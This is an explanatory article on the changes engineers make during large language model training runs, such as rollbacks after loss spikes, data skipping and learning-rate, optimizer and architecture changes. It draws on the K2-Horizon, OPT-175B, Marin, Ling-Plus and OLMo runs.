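# Changes made during large AI training runs, and whether the finished model was planned

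## What is settled before a large training run starts

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set during a training run. Over weeks or months, hundreds or thousands of processors (GPUs, or Google's equivalent, TPUs) work through trillions of fragments of text, adjusting the weights slightly after each portion. Before the run starts, its developers write a recipe that specifies the network's architecture, the data and their order, the method and pace of adjustment, the length of the run and the version of the code. Engineers often depart from this recipe during the run. They rewind the run, skip data, slow the adjustments, change the mix of text and, in a few documented cases, replace part of the network.

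### One training step

*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) gives unusually full figures for a large training run. The team, at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, trained six open models, the largest with about 375 billion parameters. The training text for the largest model consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 250,624 entries. Each training step uses one batch of 4,096 sequences of 8,192 tokens each, or about 33.6 million tokens. Pre-training took 450,000 steps, or 15.1 trillion tokens.

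A step begins when the software draws a batch from several sources (web pages, code, mathematics and so on) in set proportions, the data mixture. At every position in every sequence, the network assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is the average error of these predictions:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of predictions and pᵢ is the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. A network that gave all 250,624 tokens equal probability would have a loss of about 12.4. Near the end of the flagship's first 210,000 steps, the loss averaged 0.88, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 41% on the correct token, assuming natural logarithms, as is usual. A sudden jump in the loss is called a loss spike, and it may fade within a few steps or ruin the run.

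Next the software computes the gradient: for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Moving every weight against its gradient lowers the loss. A single odd batch can produce a huge gradient, so the K2 Team capped its overall size, the gradient norm, at 1.0, a precaution that engineers call clipping. The optimizer then turns the gradient into changes in the weights. The team used AdamW, long a standard choice, which stores two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient (m) and one of its square (v). Leaving out small corrections, it updates a weight w by the rule

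w ← w − η × (m / √v + λ × w)

The learning rate η sets the size of the change, and the weight decay λ pulls every weight slightly towards zero. Dividing by √v makes the changes more similar in size across weights with large and small gradients. At the K2 settings, m reflects roughly the last ten steps and v roughly the last twenty.

These averages are the optimizer state. A run that resumes from the weights alone has to rebuild them, and its first updates can be badly scaled and raise the loss. A checkpoint, the saved copy from which a run can resume, therefore usually holds the weights, the optimizer state and the position in the data. The K2 software saved one about every 250 steps. Resuming from the latest checkpoint is a restart, and resuming from an earlier one is a rollback. Both discard some training, which the K2 Team calls an erased branch. The team calls the chain of segments that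 leads to the final model the accepted trajectory.

The learning rate changes over the run according to a schedule. A high rate makes fast progress but can destabilise the network, while a low one lets the loss settle. The flagship's rate rose over 4,500 steps to its peak of 0.00014, stayed there for the first phase of pre-training, and did not fall until mid-training.

Mid-training is the second of three stages. Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a broad corpus, takes most of the computation. Mid-training continues the same task on more selected data, usually at a falling or lower learning rate. For the flagship, it covered about 1.9 trillion tokens and lengthened the text the model can handle at once from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Post-training then shapes the model for use through examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which software scores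 the model's attempts and training favours the successful ones. Each stage starts from a checkpoint of the stage before, so whatever engineers do during pre-training affects the later stages.

### What the recipe fixes

Two other projects allow a comparison of launch settings. Meta AI trained OPT-175B to roughly match GPT-3, and *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports its settings and difficulties. Marin, an "open lab" at Stanford, aims to make public the whole process of developing a model as well as the model itself (Kilaru and Hall, 2025, *Stanford's Marin foundation model*). It has published retrospectives on its 32-billion-parameter model and an earlier 8-billion-parameter model. The K2 column below gives the settings for the flagship's first phase.

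| | OPT-175B | Marin 32B | K2-Horizon 375B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 96 | 64 | 61 |
| Tokens per batch | 2 million | 33.6 million | 33.6 million |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00012 | 0.0007 | 0.00014 |
| Schedule | rise over 2,000 steps, then fall to 10% of peak over 300 billion tokens | rise over 1% of steps, plateau, fall over 40% of steps | rise over 4,500 steps, then plateau |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.073 |
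| Cap on gradient norm | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Data | mostly English books, news, web and Reddit text | 97% web-derived text, the rest code and mathematics | web text, code, mathematics, science and multilingual text, partly synthetic |

Values set before launch can still change during a run. All three runs started with the gradient norm capped at 1.0, but engineers later lowered the cap to 0.3 for part of the OPT run and to 0.2 for Marin 32B.

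Developers mostly pick these numbers by extrapolating from small experiments. The K2 Team first aimed for a batch of 67 million tokens, close to what the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used for its V3 model. It then tested batch size on three much smaller networks. Halving the batch cut the final training loss by 2.7%, 5.1% and 3.4%. On held-out text, the loss fell by only 1.1% and 0.4% for two of the networks and rose by 0.1% for the third. The team halved the flagship's batch on this fairly thin evidence. It also found that the best learning rate fell roughly with the square root of the number of active parameters, and it used that rule to guide its choices up to full size.

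Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide by the company that made the SmolLM models, makes this practice a rule by advising teams to change nothing in a proven baseline without a test showing that the change helps. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* lists separate trials of the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the learning-rate schedule and many data sources. It reports that a smooth cosine-shaped decline in the learning rate worked best and that a plateau followed by a decline "isn't terrible".

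Marin's main runs used the plateau anyway, to leave the length of the run open. A cosine decline needs a planned end date, because every value on the curve depends on the length of the run. With a plateau, as Marin puts it in the 8B retrospective, a team can train for as long as it likes "without needing to pre-register cooldowns". The 8B run left much more than its length open. The team did not know the best recipe, so it started with what it had and planned to adapt. The run went through five phases, none of them planned in advance, and time and data drove most of the changes.

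The hardware may not be settled either. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that the 32B model began training on TPUs that the provider could reclaim at short notice, and the team moved to older, dedicated machines when spare capacity became scarce.

### Why developers rarely repeat a full-scale run

According to *No Second Run* (SII and Xinxu AI, 2026), a full-length run takes hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours over months, and most projects can afford only one. The two organisations spent three months training 801-30B-A3B on 11.8 trillion tokens. The model has 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. An experiment that isolates a single cause takes GPU-weeks, so developers never test most of their hypotheses at full length. *Puro-2B* (2026) notes that even a fully reproducible pipeline may cost too much for a small group to rerun.

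Shorter trial runs are a partial substitute. The 801 team ran two pilots, the first to 1 trillion tokens and the second to 3 trillion, and revised data and settings after each. After 1 trillion tokens, the average score over 22 benchmarks was 47.78 in the first pilot, 51.96 in the second and 56.83 in the main run. The gains are large, but data and settings changed together, so it is unclear which revisions produced them.

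The pilots did not solve every problem either. The 801 network is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, and in the second pilot one layer distributed its tokens very unevenly. After the fix, the measured imbalance was around 5 at 3 trillion tokens in the main run, compared with more than 14 in the pilot, but it then rose to a high plateau. SII and Xinxu AI are also sceptical of extrapolating from small models. Small differences grow over trillions of tokens, and using a series of larger and larger test runs relies on only size changing from one run to the next.

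Engineers usually fix a flaw during the run instead of starting over. The 801 team did this, using AI agents to trace faults through the project's records while training continued. Marin's 32B model had trained on 2.7 trillion tokens when its loss spikes became unmanageable, so the team changed the network and continued from the existing weights. Restarting is possible when the model is small and the flaw shows early, because less work is lost. Hugging Face restarted SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, after 1 trillion tokens of a run that eventually covered 11 trillion.

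### What counts as an intervention

A mid-run intervention is a deliberate decision, made after launch, to change a run's data, settings, code or the point where it resumes. Most interruptions don't meet this definition. Processors fail often at this scale, and during the two months of training OPT-175B, Zhang and colleagues counted at least 35 manual restarts after hardware failures and estimated more than 70 automatic ones. In the manual restarts, people removed the faulty machines and resumed from the last saved checkpoint, which did not change the course of training.

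The K2 Team uses a narrower definition. It treats automatic restarts as routine and reserves the word "interventions" for deliberate human changes to a run's configuration, data or code. Taken literally, this excludes an engineer's decision to go back to an older checkpoint, which changes none of the three, although the team discusses the flagship's 40 rollbacks under the heading "Findings and interventions". The wider definition includes that decision because the engineer chooses which stretch of training the finished model keeps and which becomes an erased branch. It excludes a rollback that monitoring software performs under a preset rule, because nobody makes a choice when the rule is triggered.

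A scheduled drop in the learning rate is part of the recipe, however large its effect. An unplanned adjustment counts as a change to the run even if circumstances forced the team to make it. For example, when Marin 32B went from four groups of TPUs to three, the team cut the batch size from 8,192 sequences to 7,680 so that it would divide evenly by three.

Some training runs don't need emergency fixes. The three models in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) finished training with no loss spikes, the largest after 17 trillion tokens. Their engineers may still have changed data or settings for other reasons.

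### Whose runs are on the record

Detailed knowledge of mid-run decisions comes from a handful of projects. Zhang and colleagues released the logbook of OPT-175B. Marin wrote its retrospectives after the runs and warns that the 8B one may contain minor inaccuracies. The K2 Team released 380 checkpoints and the logs of 58 training runs, and the 801 report describes how its team diagnosed faults. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists what an outsider needs to repeat the recipe: checkpoints from every major stage, configurations, data mixtures, code and evaluation procedures. An outsider who wants to know what engineers did during the run needs logs, preferably including those from discarded branches of the run.

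Developers of closed models, which customers reach only through a company's service, publish much less. In *What Carries Forward*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored 41 releases, none of them closed models, on 24 criteria for disclosure about pre-training. The results were still poor. The 27 releases that offered weights but little else met 5.2 criteria on average, compared with 16.1 for the 14 with open data and code. Only two of the 41 met the criterion for reporting the computation used in the final training run. On closed developers, Islam and Zaman cite Xu and Mustafaraj (2024), who traced OpenAI's documentation of its GPT models and found it clearer about limitations and uses but more opaque about development. How often such companies rewind or alter a run is not publicly known.

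Open runs may be a poor guide to closed ones. The 801 team was newly formed, and Marin trained on TPUs that Google provided through a research programme. A large company can pay for more pilot runs and may have fewer surprises. But it may also train bigger models with newer methods, where more can go wrong, so it is unclear whether closed runs have more or fewer surprises than open ones.

The open runs can help answer a narrower question, which is whether the finished model follows from the recipe or from decisions made during training. The K2 Team made its key pre-training choices in advance, through small experiments, because that stage takes most of the computation. Marin's 8B team expected to improvise and did. How much a team planned doesn't settle the question, because a careful plan can break down during training and an improvised change can barely affect the final weights. The answer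 depends on what the engineers changed and how different the model would have been without those changes.

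## Rolling back to a checkpoint and skipping data after a loss spike

When the loss jumps during a run, engineers can let the spike pass, return to a checkpoint and repeat that stretch of training, or skip the data on which the loss jumped. The K2 Team returned to earlier checkpoints so often while pre-training its 375-billion-parameter flagship model that the discarded branches contain more loss spikes (222) than the branch it kept (154).

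### Narrow and wide spikes

Most spikes are brief. In one example from phase 1 of the flagship's pre-training, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step and training continued unaffected. Half of the spikes on the accepted trajectory in that phase lasted four steps or fewer. In a much worse spike that began at step 84,114, the loss climbed from about 0.9 to 5.4, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.5% on the correct token. It stayed above 2 for 151 steps and was still high when that branch ended at step 84,547. The run resumed from step 82,001, and this time the loss stayed level over the same steps.

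Engineers worry more about how long a loss spike lasts than how high it rises. *Every FLOP Counts* (Ling Team, 2025) describes the training of Ling-Plus, a 290-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Ant Group. In the team's experience, short spikes do little harm, but long ones can damage both the stability of the run and the quality of the model. Long spikes are a particular risk for mixture-of-experts models because they bring a surge in the gradients that can unbalance how the network distributes tokens among its experts. This imbalance tends to grow and destabilise the whole network.

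The K2 Team had followed the same principle with K2-V2, its earlier 70-billion-parameter model. It let narrow spikes pass and rolled back only after wide ones, because it had seen wide spikes sometimes hurt the model's performance on later tasks. Both teams present this as a lesson from experience, not the result of a controlled test.

### Why the loss jumps

Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one may be at work in the same run.

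One possible explanation is a lag in the optimizer. AdamW divides the average gradient, m, by √v, where v is the average of the squared gradients. When gradients suddenly grow, v takes time to catch up, so the division shrinks the updates too little. Suppose a weight's gradient has been steady at 1 and then sits at 10 for ten steps. With a common setting, where v covers roughly the last thousand steps, m/√v rises from 1 to about 4.9, so the weight moves almost five times as far per step as before. At the K2 settings, where v covers far fewer steps, the ratio rises to just 1.08. Real gradients are noisier than this, but the lag on its own looks like a weak explanation for the flagship's spikes.

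Another cause lies in the output layer, where the network gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier work showing that AdamW tends to add such a number as a side effect. For the output layer, the gradients of all the tokens sum to zero, so a plain optimizer would not change the average logit. AdamW divides each gradient by its own √v, which differs greatly between frequent and rare tokens, so the updates no longer sum to zero. The average logit then drifts, faster at high learning rates and further in long runs.

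This drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but large runs do much of their arithmetic in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, but 0.5 apart between 64 and 128. Two tokens with logits of 100.0 and 100.2 therefore get the same score, although the second should be about 22% more likely.

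Chen and colleagues tested this with networks of 28 million parameters, trained on about 28 times as much text as a standard rule of thumb recommends for that size. They varied only the precision of the output layer and used five random starting points. The runs that both stored and computed the layer in 16 bits failed first. Those that stored it in 32 bits but computed it in 16, the usual practice, failed later. Those that used 32 bits throughout stayed stable, even though their logits grew too. Three remedies (a penalty on large logits, re-centring the output weights after each step, and a simpler optimizer for the output layer) all prevented the failures and kept the rounding error small.

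This is good evidence that rounding turns drift into failure, at least in small networks. But these failures are slow, come late in a run and don't recover, unlike the flagship's sudden spikes. The same researchers produced fast spikes that recovered, most of which disappeared when they let the normalisation layers, which keep signals inside the network at a steady size, learn their own scale. To provoke spikes in small networks, they used peak learning rates of around 0.1, some 700 times the flagship's, and they acknowledge that the findings may not apply to spikes in larger models.

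The attention layers compute logits too, which determine how much weight each token gives to the tokens before it. These logits can also grow until training becomes unstable. Chen and colleagues took the standard precaution of normalising the inputs to these logits in all their runs, so that they could study the output layer alone.

Takase, Kiyono and colleagues (2023), in *Spike No More*, looked at the network's starting values. They assumed, from preliminary experiments, that a spike comes from a sudden growth in the gradient norm. The gradient travels backwards through the network, and each sub-layer can enlarge it. For a feed-forward sub-layer, they put the largest possible enlargement at

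1 + (σ₁σ₂ / σₓ) × C

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of the sub-layer's two sets of weights, σₓ is the spread of the signal that bypasses the sub-layer, and C grows with the network's width. These factors multiply. If each of 48 sub-layers enlarged the gradient by 10%, the total would be a factor of about 97. The usual starting values make the weights small, but they make the bypassing signal small too, so the ratio is large in the early layers.

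Takase and colleagues raised the spread of the input signal to nearly 1, which prevented spikes in networks of 350 million and 1.7 billion parameters. With the standard settings, the larger network's loss exploded at about step 13,000. The change has to be made before training starts, so it can't help a team whose run is already spiking.

The gradient norm does not give much warning either. The K2 Team modelled the chance that a spike would begin at each step of the flagship's run. The odds nearly doubled for each standard deviation increase in the gradient norm over the preceding ten steps (a factor of 1.9 in phase 1 and 1.8 in phase 2). Gradient norms from earlier steps did not measurably improve the prediction, and the team thinks the late rise may already be part of the spike.

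The learning rate probably matters as well. K2-V2's rate fell steadily, and the vast majority of its spikes came in the first 40% of the run. The flagship and four of its smaller siblings held their peak rate throughout pre-training, and only 43% to 67% of their spikes came that early. The smallest sibling's rate did fall, and 91% of its spikes came that early, but it is also much smaller than the others and trained on less text, so the comparison is weak evidence at best.

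### How the K2 Team finds spikes

To count spikes, the K2 Team measures how far each loss value lies above the recent norm:

z = (y − m) / (1.4826 × MAD)

Here y is the loss at the current step and m is the median loss over a trailing window that covers 1% of the run's length. MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance between the loss and its rolling median in the same window. The factor 1.4826 makes the result comparable to a standard deviation when the noise follows a bell curve. A few extreme values barely move a median, so one spike doesn't hide the next. The team flags a spike when z exceeds 5 and considers it over once z has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row. It used the same formula for K2-V2 and K2-Horizon.

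The single-step spike from 0.89 to 1.07 had a z of about 15, so the ordinary fluctuation in the loss was about 0.012. At that point in the run, a loss above roughly 0.95 would have counted as a spike. On the phase-1 accepted trajectory, the median spike peaked at a z of about 17 and the largest at about 950.

The team applied this formula to the logs of both the accepted trajectory and the erased branches. To decide what to do while the flagship was training, it relied on a simpler automatic monitor:

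1. Every 30 minutes, the monitor reads the loss at each step over the last 35 minutes.
2. It looks for ten consecutive steps in which every loss is above 0.97 and at least one is above 1.2. A single noisy step can't meet the first condition, and a slight but lasting rise can't meet the second.
3. If it finds such a stretch, it relaunches the run from the last checkpoint at or before the first flagged step. A spike that starts at step 199,555, for example, sends the run back to step 199,500.
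4. A looser test looks for five consecutive steps above 0.95 with at least one above 0.99. It only sends the engineers a notification.

K2-V2 had a monitor of the same design, with a strict test that triggered a restart and a looser one that triggered a message.

The thresholds are fixed loss values, so engineers have to retune them when the normal loss changes. The flagship's normal loss changed because the team switched to a new data mixture for phase 2. The average loss in that phase started at 1.10, fell to 1.01 by step 50,000 and ended at 0.98. Ordinary steps would have met the 0.97 condition for most of phase 2, so the published values suit phase 1 much better. The monitor also tracks only the training loss.

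### The flagship's record

The K2 Team's standard response to a loss spike was to resume from the latest checkpoint. The run went back further 40 times, 29 in phase 1 and 11 in phase 2, and 35 of these rollbacks followed a spike. The table gives the team's published figures for all six models. Its last column is the deepest rollback multiplied by the batch size.

| Run | Steps | Spikes on accepted trajectory | Spikes on erased branches | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback (steps) | Deepest rollback (billion tokens) |
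|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 6,005 | 50 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 453 | 9 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 22,124 | 441 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 2,747 | 55 |
| 36B (mixture of experts) | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 2,072 | 41 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 4,217 | 141 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 3,761 | 126 |

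The flagship's deepest rollback was 4,217 steps. At about 34 million tokens a step, it discarded training on about 0.14 trillion tokens, which is 2% of the 7.05 trillion in phase 1 and a little under 1% of all pre-training. The 7B model once went back 22,124 steps, or 0.44 trillion tokens. The computation needed per token depends mainly on the number of active parameters, about 7 billion in that model and 24 billion in the flagship, so the two rollbacks wasted roughly the same amount.

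Branches that were later erased by rewinding account for 69% of the flagship's spikes in phase 1 and 35% in phase 2. These shares overstate how many separate problems the rewinding removed, because the team counts a spike again each time a replay runs into it. Near the end of phase 1, the team resumed from a single checkpoint more than forty times. If most of those attempts ended in a spike, those spikes make up about a fifth of the 184 erased in that phase.

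Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, well above the 12.4 that random guessing would give. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500, and the loss spiked again in nearly the same place. Of ten resumed attempts in all, six reached step 199,538, and in five of those the loss spiked there or within the next four steps.

The run got past the spike around step 199,540 only after a rollback to step 196,000, which discarded about 3,500 steps, or 0.12 trillion tokens. The new branch showed no spike there, and neither did four later resumes from step 199,500, presumably from a checkpoint the new branch had saved. But spikes soon appeared near steps 199,860 and 199,900, and then near 200,520. After the last of these, the run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times and moved on only after a rollback to step 200,000.

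The checkpoint at step 199,500 most likely already contained the problem, although the loss still looked normal at that step. Resuming from it brought the problem back each time, while restarting from an older checkpoint gave the network a chance to take a slightly different path.

The K2 Team knows its monitor can get stuck in this way and chose not to prevent it. Engineers take repeated failures at the same step as a sign that the checkpoint is bad, and one of them then decides how far to go back. In mid-training, which mostly used lower learning rates, the flagship needed only three rollbacks, the longest of which went back 1,249 steps.

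### Skipping the data

Engineers can also assume that the data caused the problem. After a spike, they can return to an earlier checkpoint and skip the batches around the spike. Or the software can check the loss on each batch and, if it is abnormal, discard the update before it changes the weights. Either way, the model doesn't learn from the text in those batches.

According to Chen and colleagues, Google's engineers dealt with loss spikes in PaLM, a large language model from 2022, by returning to earlier checkpoints and skipping data near the spike. They also replayed the same batches from different checkpoints, and the spikes did not recur, so the batches could not have caused the spikes by themselves. The data may still have contributed, since a batch may be harmless with one set of weights and cause a spike with another. The Ling Team likewise attributes spikes to particular combinations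 of data and optimizer state.

The K2-Horizon runs allow a second, rougher test of whether bad batches cause spikes, because the 7B and 32B models received the same batches at every step. The 7B model had 509 spikes, counting those on erased branches, and the 32B model had 105. The 3.7B and 36B models also shared their batches, and they had 226 and 33 spikes. The models differ in size, design and learning rate, and the K2 Team doesn't report whether the spikes fell at the same steps. Still, if bad batches were the main cause, the counts within each pair would probably be much closer.

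For Ling-Plus, the Ling Team automated the skipping. When a wide spike first appears, the software skips the update, saves the data and tries the training step again with the same data. If the loss spikes again, it lowers the learning rate for that step. *Every FLOP Counts* also covers a training method called EDiT, in which groups of processors train separately for a while and then combine their results. The software leaves out any group whose changes look abnormal, which in effect skips the data that group has just processed.

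The Ling Team calls its skip-and-retry rule relatively effective. It reports no wide spikes or failures after combining the rule with other measures, including a penalty that keeps the load on the experts balanced, so it is unclear how much the skipping contributed.

Chen and colleagues tested skipping separately, in small networks prone to fast spikes. They skipped every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from the average of the last 1,000 steps, and restored the optimizer state from one or two steps earlier. The spikes returned a few steps later. They concluded that the problem was in the weights and optimizer state, and that the skipped batches had only triggered it.

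The researchers also looked at single tokens. In one spike, the network had to complete the word "Commandery" after "Command" in a text about a war commemoration. It gave nearly all its probability to an unrelated fragment, and the loss on the correct token was 610. When the researchers replaced "Command" with a comma, the loss fell to 12.7. Other small edits to the preceding text had a similar effect, and the researchers found no pattern in the high-loss tokens that a filter could use.

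These results come from small networks with very high learning rates, so they don't prove that skipping is useless in a large run. But the flagship's trouble after step 199,500 looks similar. Rewinding moved the spikes a few hundred steps later, and the team had to rewind again. Postponing a spike may be good enough if the run can continue for long stretches between spikes, as the flagship did. On Marin 32B, the team's first remedies did not last, and it eventually changed the network.

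### Which branch becomes the model

A rollback changes the path the weights take but not the training data, as long as the run then repeats the same batches. Replays from the same checkpoint can still end differently, probably because of small rounding differences between runs on many processors. At step 199,538, one attempt in six got past the loss spike. The finished model comes from the branch that gets past the spike, and on the flagship the monitor checked only the training loss to decide this.

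The training loss doesn't always show when a model gets worse. In the first stage of mid-training, the scores of the K2 Team's 3.7B model fell by about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, and about 15 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without a spike in the loss. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint the team evaluated. A monitor based on those tests would have flagged this episode, but might not have flagged many of the loss spikes that led to restarts.

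Skipping batches changes what the model reads, though usually by a tiny amount. One of the flagship's batches is about 0.0002% of its pre-training text, so a hundred skipped batches would come to 0.02%. But the skipped text is not a random sample, because the rule picks out the text the network predicts worst. Chen and colleagues found that leaving out the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss removed the major spikes but made the training loss worse overall. Dropping whole batches is less selective and may do less damage, since most of each batch is ordinary text.

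The monitor's automatic restarts are routine repair, but returning to step 196,000 was a mid-run intervention. Returning to a different checkpoint would have led to slightly different weights. PaLM's engineers also intervened when they chose which data to skip.

Some cases are harder to classify as planned or unplanned. The Ling Team's software skips updates automatically, so its rule is part of the recipe, but nobody could have known at launch which updates it would skip. For its flagship model, the K2 Team planned for an engineer to step in when the monitor got stuck, but left the decision to that engineer. Letting a spike pass can also be a choice if an engineer sees the notification and does nothing.

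The number of such choices in the flagship's history is unknown. The K2 Team counts any rewind of more than 250 steps as a rollback, whether the monitor or an engineer triggered it, so some of the 40 rollbacks may have been automatic. Engineers may also have ordered some of the shorter rewinds, which the team counts as restarts.

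## Changing the learning rate, the optimizer or the architecture during the run

A rollback repeats the training under the same recipe. If that recipe caused the loss to spike, the loss will probably spike again, and engineers will have to change the recipe. They can lower the learning rate, cap the largest updates, switch to another optimizer or add a component to the network. They also change the learning rate on stable runs, usually because the run turns out shorter or longer than planned.

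### What each change does

Lowering the learning rate stops the weights from overshooting. Suppose the loss depends on a single weight w as ½hw², a bowl whose steepness is h. The gradient is then hw, and the simplest update rule gives

w ← w − η × hw = (1 − ηh) × w

The weight approaches the bottom of the bowl as long as ηh stays below 2. With a learning rate η of 0.00012, OPT-175B's peak, and an illustrative curvature h of 20,000, ηh is 2.4. Each step then multiplies w by −1.4, and after ten steps the weight is about 29 times further from the bottom. Halving the rate changes the multiplier to −0.2, and the weight settles almost at once. AdamW rescales every gradient, so its limit is different, but it can overshoot in the same way. A lower rate also slows learning in all the directions that were already stable.

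Re-warming means dropping the learning rate to near zero and raising it again over hundreds or thousands of steps. Engineers do this after changing the network or the optimizer, because the optimizer's running averages of the gradient and its square (m and v) still reflect the old gradients. Small updates limit the damage from these outdated averages while they adjust. Small updates also lower the loss temporarily, so the run can look better during re-warming than it is.

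When software clips gradients at a cap c, it replaces the gradient g by

g × min(1, c / ‖g‖)

where ‖g‖ is the gradient norm. A cap of 1.0 does nothing to a run whose gradient norm is usually 0.2, while a cap of 0.2 trims every gradient above the usual size. Under AdamW this is less drastic than it sounds. If the cap shrank all gradients by the same factor, m and √v would shrink together and the update would barely change. A tight cap mainly reduces the influence of an unusually large gradient compared with its neighbours.

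A new optimizer starts from the same weights but computes different updates from the same gradients. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) doesn't divide by √v, so weights with small gradients hardly move. Muon, a newer method, treats a layer's weights as a matrix and makes the update more even in size across the matrix's directions. Each optimizer needs its own learning rate, and the old optimizer's stored averages are of limited use to the new one.

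Adding a component changes the function that the network computes. Engineers can do it during a run only if the new part fits around the existing weights. They then start the new network from the old weights, which is called a warm start.

### OPT-175B's planned and actual schedules

Zhang and colleagues at Meta trained OPT-175B between November 2021 and January 2022. They largely copied GPT-3's settings, partly to reduce the risk of instability. They also left out parts of the Pile, a large public text collection, that tended to cause jumps in the gradient norm when they trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

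After its initial rise, the learning rate was meant to fall in a straight line. At t tokens it would be roughly

0.00012 × (1 − 0.9 × t / 300 billion)

and the decline would take about 150,000 steps. The run did not follow this line. Whenever the loss diverged, the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and resumed at a lower rate, which let training continue. The paper plots the resulting curve as the "empirical" schedule. It also plots the model's error on held-out text, on which the team reports clear effects from the changes in the rate.

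After a divergence, the OPT-175B team had to decide how far back to restart, and it used two signals. The model's weights were in a 16-bit format that rounds very small numbers to zero, so the software multiplied the loss by a large factor before computing gradients and divided it out afterwards. Software of this kind lowers the factor when gradients overflow the format, so a collapse towards zero means that they keep overflowing. Zhang and colleagues noticed that divergences coincided with such collapses and with a jump in the size of the final layer's activations. They chose checkpoints at which the factor was still at least 1 and after which the activations shrank instead of growing without limit. Because the second condition depends on what happened after the checkpoint, the engineers presumably had to try a continuation, or read the log of a failed one, before they knew that a checkpoint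 was good.

They made several other changes during the run:

- Early in training, they cut the cap on the gradient norm from 1.0 to 0.3, which helped with stability.
- They replaced AdamW with plain SGD. The loss soon stopped improving, and they switched back.
- They reset the factor that scales the loss. This rescued the run from some divergences but not all.
- They moved to a newer version of Megatron, the library that splits the model across GPUs. This made training faster and also eased the growth in the signals, a surprising effect for a software upgrade.

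The team made these changes one after another on a single run, under pressure to keep it going, so the paper can report what seemed to help but not how much each change contributed. It refers readers to the 114-page logbook for exact details. In *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, Meta presents the release of the "full logbook" as a way to let other researchers build on the work.

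### Schedules that end early or late

Changes of length are gentler, and their effect depends heavily on when they happen. Many teams use a cosine schedule. With a floor at 10% of the peak, the rate after a fraction x of the planned length is

η = η_peak × (0.1 + 0.45 × (1 + cos πx))

The learning rate curve is nearly flat at first. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), a study of how architecture affects training on long texts, trained many small models for 140 billion tokens on a schedule meant for 5 trillion. At that point the rate has fallen by less than 0.2%. One model trained with a 7-trillion-token schedule gave near-identical results, as the formula would suggest. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) relies on the same flatness. It followed the original schedule of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, for 90,000 steps and then lowered the rate to zero over another 10,000.

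Late in the run, the learning rate depends heavily on the planned length. After 4 trillion tokens, a schedule planned for 5 trillion is down to about 19% of its peak, while one planned for 7 trillion is still at 45%. A team that extended the run from 5 trillion to 7 trillion at that point and recalculated the curve would more than double its learning rate in a single step.

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the planned and actual lengths for its OLMo models. The table draws on *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) and *Olmo 3* (2025). The final rates of the first and third models come from the formula above.

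| Model | Planned cosine (trillion tokens) | Pre-training ended at (trillion tokens) | Final rate, share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 5 | 4 | 19% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5 | 5 | 10% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6.5 | 6 | 11% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5, second half stretched | 5.93 | 10% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 5.93 | 5.5 | 10% |

Only the cut to OLMo 2 7B left the learning rate well above its target. The effect was limited because mid-training began at that point and lowered the rate linearly to zero. On the 32B models, the cuts removed a stretch in which the rate would barely have fallen. For example, the cut to Olmo 3 32B left the rate at 0.0000621 instead of 0.00006.

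The published schedules do not show whether the institute made these decisions before or after launch. The OLMo 2 7B run probably ended when it did because the model had read its 3.9-trillion-token pre-training mixture once. Olmo 3 7B's schedule is more informative. Its first half follows a 5-trillion-token cosine, but its second half covers about 3.4 trillion tokens instead of 2.5 trillion, so that the model would also read its data exactly once. If the team had known the final length at launch, it could have used a single curve, as the institute did for the 32B model. A decision during the run therefore seems more likely, though the team could also have planned the two-part curve in advance.

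A constant learning rate needs no such adjustment, because it doesn't commit the run to a fixed length. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese project that trained two models on about 10.5 trillion tokens each. The team kept the rate constant in its main run, partly because under a cosine schedule any intermediate checkpoint has already gone through part of the decline. Whenever it needed a finished model, it copied the run at that point and lowered the rate to zero on the copy, so the main run could continue. The number of steps in the configuration files was only an upper bound, and the team set the actual end of each phase by choosing a checkpoint.

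Before launch, the LLM-jp team compared the two approaches in runs of about 2 trillion tokens on a small model. A plateau with a long decline beat a cosine schedule on both the loss and the benchmark scores, whereas Marin's experiments had favoured the cosine. The two projects tested different models and settings, so the choice of schedule may matter less than the length of the final decline. That length had a large effect in LLM-jp's tests.

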